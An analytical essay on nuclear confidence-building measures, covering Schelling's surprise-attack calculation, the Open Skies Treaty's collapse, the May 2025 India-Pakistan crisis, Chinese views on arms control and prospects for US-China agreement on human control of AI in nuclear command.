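The scale describes "expected effectiveness", which is inferred from the theory of costly signals and not tested with the data. The dataset counts most measures from signature without recording when a state left. It includes only formal agreements, so the Lima and Shenzhen understandings on human control would not qualify. To learn whether rivals with more measures fought less, a researcher would have to add records of conflict and account for bias in which states sign. No well-known study seems to have done this convincingly for confidence-building measures.

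In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu accounted for some states being more inclined than others to join the NPT, and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. But the NPT has nearly 200 members, while only a few pairs of states have a nuclear hotline, which is probably too few for a similar analysis. Results from larger groups of states may also not apply to these pairs. In *International institutions are the key* (2006), Hasenclever and Weiffen conclude that institutions shared by democracies are particularly good at stopping disputes from becoming wars, but most nuclear rivalries are not between two democracies.

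Formal models work out what would have to be true for a measure to help. The economist Thomas Schelling described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", which a short calculation can illustrate. Suppose a leader thinks an attack is coming with probability p. Waiting and then suffering the attack would cost L more than striking first. Striking when no attack was coming would cost W, the price of an unnecessary war. Striking makes sense only if:

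p × L > (1 − p) × W, which means p > W ÷ (W + L)

If W is 90 and L is 10, because most of the state's forces would survive an attack, the leader would need to be more than 90% sure that an attack was coming before striking first. If the forces are vulnerable and L is 60, while W is still 90, the leader would need to be only more than 60% sure. The rival can make the same calculation, so fear on one side raises p on the other. CBMs are meant to lower p, while harder-to-find forces lower L. The model shows how a notice or a phone call could prevent a war that neither side wants. It doesn't show how often real leaders come close to the threshold, and it doesn't cover a leader who wants the war.

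Wargames show how people act in a nuclear crisis, though the stakes are imaginary. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports the most relevant one, which had 580 players. Some teams had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command, and some knew that their own was vulnerable. Knowing about the vulnerability did not make teams rush to use nuclear weapons, but it encouraged some to automate launch or delegate it in advance. Teams that were confident in their hack were the larger danger, because they attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

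This gives some support to the proposed rules against cyberattacks on nuclear command. But the game did not include such a rule, and nobody seems to have run a comparable game with one. A designer could get direct evidence cheaply by giving half the teams a ban or a hotline and comparing their decisions with those of the other teams.

### Open Skies and Russia's retreat from transparency

Measures that operate while relations are strained are informative because improving relations can't explain their results. The Treaty on Open Skies, in force from 2002, allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's territory at 72 hours' notice. Thirty-four states joined, including the United States and Russia, and made more than 1,500 flights. Officers from the host country travelled on board, and any member could obtain the photographs. American satellites took better pictures,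 but most members had no such satellites, and a government could show Open Skies photographs to anyone without exposing a secret source.

The disputes that weakened the Open Skies Treaty were partly about territory. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its enclave on the Baltic, and refused flights close to two breakaway regions of Georgia that it recognises as states. The United States restricted Russian flights in return. The Trump administration also claimed that Russia was using photographs from its flights to help it target American and European infrastructure, which illustrates the trade-off between transparency and security. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, although many European allies wanted it to stay. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to share their photographs with the United States. It did not get the assurances it wanted, and left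 in December 2021.

Russia invaded Ukraine about two months after it left the Open Skies Treaty. Even without the treaty's observation flights, commercial satellites photographed Russian troops preparing, and American officials warned of an invasion for weeks. The treaty's collapse looks more like a result of the hostility than a cause of the war. Europe did lose pictures that both sides accepted as genuine, and regular work that brought their officers together.

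Russia had begun to withdraw from other arrangements much earlier. In 2007 it suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft and allowed inspections. It formally left in 2023, and NATO members then suspended the treaty too. The Vienna Document, which covers troop exercises, remains in effect only formally. Its members discussed between 2019 and 2021 whether to extend such agreements to military AI, but Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks an update is unlikely soon because the war in Ukraine has destroyed the necessary trust.

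The conventional forces treaty, which was at level 4 on the Tübingen scale, no longer operates. But Russia promised to keep giving notice of missile launches, which is far less demanding. The demanding measures that should reassure a rival most also give a hostile government more to gain by leaving. A scale of expected effectiveness would need to include the chance that a measure is still in force when a crisis comes.

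### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Four days of fighting followed, which *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) describes as the worst between the two countries since 1999. *Four Days in May* (Clary, Stimson Center, 2025) reports that, for the first time, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at India, and both attacked with drones.

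The two countries had decades of agreed measures to draw on.

| Measure | What happened | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline between the heads of military operations | India tried to explain its first strikes and, by its own account, met a curt refusal; on 10 May the two officers agreed a ceasefire | None at the start, but it carried the final agreement |
| 1988 promise not to attack nuclear facilities | It seems to have held | Removed one cause of escalation, though rumours of a breach spread |
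| 1991 rule keeping combat aircraft at least 10 km from the other side's airspace | No evidence that crewed aircraft crossed the border; drones did | Probably small, since both air forces feared the other's air defences |
| 2005 agreement on notice of ballistic missile tests | Did not apply to missiles fired in combat | None |

The hotline did not end the fighting by itself. The Stimson Center credits the United States with a major role, especially in the last hours, when both sides relied on Washington to carry messages. India denies that anyone mediated. Either way, the two officers could arrange the details of the ceasefire quickly once their leaders wanted to stop. Grare (2025) notes in *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* that the ceasefire broke down within hours, but the fighting did not resume in earnest.

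McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers for BASIC, a British think tank. She concludes that both sides thought they could control escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first. That belief made them bolder with conventional weapons. Her interviewees spoke after the crisis had ended safely, which may have made it seem more controllable than it was. Clary finds that both sides tried to limit the violence, but that each was sometimes surprised by the other's choices and probably saw some of the other's responses as escalation.

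False reports, including a deepfake video of a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, made it harder for everyone to follow events. A hotline between officers who know each other offers some protection against this if they answer it.

### Conditions for success

Scholars most often name a shared fear of accidents as the condition for confidence-building measures (CBMs) to work between rivals. CNAS bases its proposals for military AI on the interest all countries have in avoiding unintended war. Miotto thinks states also need some trust before they can negotiate measures meant to create it. If he is right, the rivals who most need CBMs are the least able to agree on them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the 1963 hotline within eight months of nearly going to war, which suggests that fear can substitute for trust. But fear of nuclear war did not stop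 India or Pakistan from firing missiles in 2025.

Measures also seem to last longer when armed forces run them and see a benefit for their own people. The American and Soviet navies kept meeting when diplomats had stopped talking, and the Indian and Pakistani operations chiefs still had a working hotline after their governments had cut most other ties. This may be harder to reproduce for AI, because few officers have experienced an AI failure in a warning system, whereas ship captains know the danger of another ship cutting across their bow. Chinese officers may also have less freedom to speak for themselves.

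A measure should require states to reveal few secrets. Miotto draws here on experience with cyber weapons, which are about as easy to hide as AI. Between 2013 and 2016 the members of the OSCE, including Russia and the United States, adopted 16 voluntary cyber measures, such as exchanging doctrines and reporting vulnerabilities. He finds that rivals will discuss doctrine but are unlikely to let each other observe cyber exercises. For military AI, he would begin with budgets, doctrines and visible equipment. If a drone with AI navigation appears on a border, the neighbours probably care more about why it is there than about how well its software works. His study does not cover nuclear command, where even the equipment is secret.

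The last condition is domestic support. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue that a dovish US president has to make bigger concessions than a hawkish one to get an arms control treaty through the Senate, usually in the form of defence spending. Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex while seeking votes for New START, which passed by 71 to 26. Ronald Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles passed by 93 to 5, though the two treaties and the two Senates differed in many other ways.

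Survey experiments support the same conclusion. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks asked Americans to judge a president who made a conciliatory move towards a rival. Respondents approved more when the president was described as a hawk, whether the move succeeded or failed. On this evidence, President Trump could make a stronger agreement on AI with Xi before losing public support than most of his predecessors could. Most CBMs also don't need Senate approval, which should make them politically easier to adopt. But a later president can then drop them easily, and a president withdrew the United States even from the Open Skies Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

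These findings concern American voters and senators, and tell us little about what would persuade officials in Beijing or Moscow.

### Why Chinese thinking differs

Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, thinks the usual theory of CBMs comes from American and Soviet experience and fits China badly. Each superpower feared that the other might strike first out of fear, so both gained from hotlines and notices. China had a much smaller arsenal and worried that an enemy could destroy it. China tried to reduce L in the calculation above by building more missiles and hiding them. Disclosures meant to reduce p would have made those missiles easier to find.

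*Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025) argues that history helped lead Chinese officials to see arms control as a way for stronger states to keep weaker ones behind. China decided to build nuclear weapons in 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War. In 1963, before China had tested a weapon, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to draw it into a partial test ban. When China signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests, compared with 1,050 by the United States. According to Wu, Chinese officials still put military capability and secrecy ahead of reassurance.

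Wu argues that China should become more open as its nuclear forces grow, because a state that is confident of surviving a first strike has less to lose from openness. He cites estimates that China's stockpile rose from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025. He wants Chinese officials to learn from the Cold War and the war in Ukraine, partly through unofficial dialogues, which have trained many Chinese specialists. The Pentagon stopped supporting one important type of unofficial dialogue in 2019 because official talks were making no progress. Wu also wants the United States to accept that each country can destroy the other, and to limit its missile defences and the weapons that threaten China's forces.

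The second half of this advice has little chance at present, because the United States is planning a large new missile defence. It is also hard to tell whether Wu's prediction is right. If China is reserved because it is weak, it should become more open as its arsenal grows, but if secrecy has become a habit, a larger arsenal may change nothing. China and Russia agreed in 2009 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, so China objects only to giving regular notices to states it distrusts. CISSM's *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), a University of Maryland study, likewise rejects the claim that China is "just not interested", and finds some progress during the Obama years.

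Wu's account helps explain why China accepted the Lima sentence on human control. The promise doesn't limit any Chinese weapons or reveal anything about where they are. A proposal to describe how AI supports Chinese early warning would fail because it would reveal something about the weapons' locations, even if Beijing had nothing to hide about the software.

### Three objections

Critics say that confidence-building measures (CBMs) give false reassurance. In February 1999 the leaders of India and Pakistan met in Lahore, and their officials signed a memorandum on missile-test notices and the prevention of nuclear accidents. Pakistani soldiers were already moving into Indian territory near Kargil, and the two countries were fighting there by May. Defenders usually reply that CBMs were never meant to stop a government set on changing borders. The Atlantic Council concedes this but argues that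 the measures still offer a view of a rival's capabilities and intentions. A state can also sign them without withdrawing its patrols.

That reply does not cover McClafferty's finding. If working channels and a stable nuclear balance make leaders feel safe enough to fight a limited war, the reassurance does harm even though nobody lied. Removing the hotline might make limited strikes rarer, because they would frighten everyone more, but it would also make each strike more dangerous. Most governments would rather have the hotline, though nobody has shown that they are right.

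Others object that talking to a rival rewards bad behaviour. China has expanded its arsenal quickly, and responding with respectful dialogue and American restraint may teach it that expansion brings rewards. Whether it would depends on why China is expanding. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* reports that many experts, Chinese and foreign, think China mainly wants to be sure it could retaliate. If they are right, threats would lead it to build more missiles. The objection is also stronger against Wu's larger requests than against a hotline. Giving up a missile defence would be an American concession, but a call that prevents an accidental war benefits both sides equally. China treated such calls as favours to withhold after the balloon incident of 2023, and American officials rightly complained.

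During the Cold War, confidence-building measures (CBMs) were secondary to negotiations on weapons and gained prominence only after the Soviet Union had gone, according to Krepon (1998) in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*. This contradicts the oldest complaint about CBMs, that they take the place of real limits on weapons. They often came shortly before such limits. The hotline preceded the partial test ban by weeks, and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents preceded the first limits on strategic weapons by eight months. Fisher (1998) calls CBMs "modest precursors" for states too hostile to accept anything more. The order of events doesn't prove that the measures led to the limits, since better relations could explain both.

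The nuclear powers are not negotiating limits in 2026, so confidence-building measures have little to displace. The greater danger is that a leader will cite a promise about AI as proof of responsibility while adding warheads. States without nuclear weapons have good reason to point this out, as they did in the preamble to resolution 80/23.

### Is AI the easiest nuclear subject to agree on?

In November 2026 Perry World House cautiously suggested that agreements on AI in the nuclear field might be easier to reach than agreements on other nuclear questions or on other uses of AI, two comparisons that need to be tested separately. The suggestion was the starting point of a project to find measures that Beijing and Washington could both accept.

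The United States and China have made more progress on AI than on other nuclear questions. Their presidents agreed on a sentence about human control in 2024, but the two governments have no treaty on warheads and no regular exchange of launch notices. The United States and Russia, by contrast, have no joint statement on AI, but their 1988 agreement on launch notices has outlasted almost every other nuclear measure between them. This suggests that keeping an old measure with working procedures can be easier than starting a new one.

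The UN votes of December 2025 suggest that states find it harder to agree on AI in nuclear command than on military AI in general. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution on AI in nuclear command, while only five states opposed the broader text on military AI. India had told the same UN committee that autumn, according to ORF, that human judgement and oversight were essential in military AI, yet it abstained on the nuclear text. The planned US–China channel for AI incidents is also not specific to nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* argued, by contrast, that a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control would be far easier to reach than one on other autonomous weapons, which armed forces see more like ordinary equipment.

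The votes are an imperfect test because the nuclear resolution asked for much more than the Lima sentence, but that difference is informative. Leaders fear a machine's mistake more with nuclear weapons than with any other weapon, so they readily promise that a person will give the order. They are also more secretive about nuclear weapons, so they resist almost any question about what that person sees first. The Perry World House claim therefore holds, at least between Washington and Beijing, for the promise that demands least of them, and so far for little else. A harder test would be whether both governments will publish a list of the nuclear warning tasks that a person must carry out, which they could do without describing their equipment.
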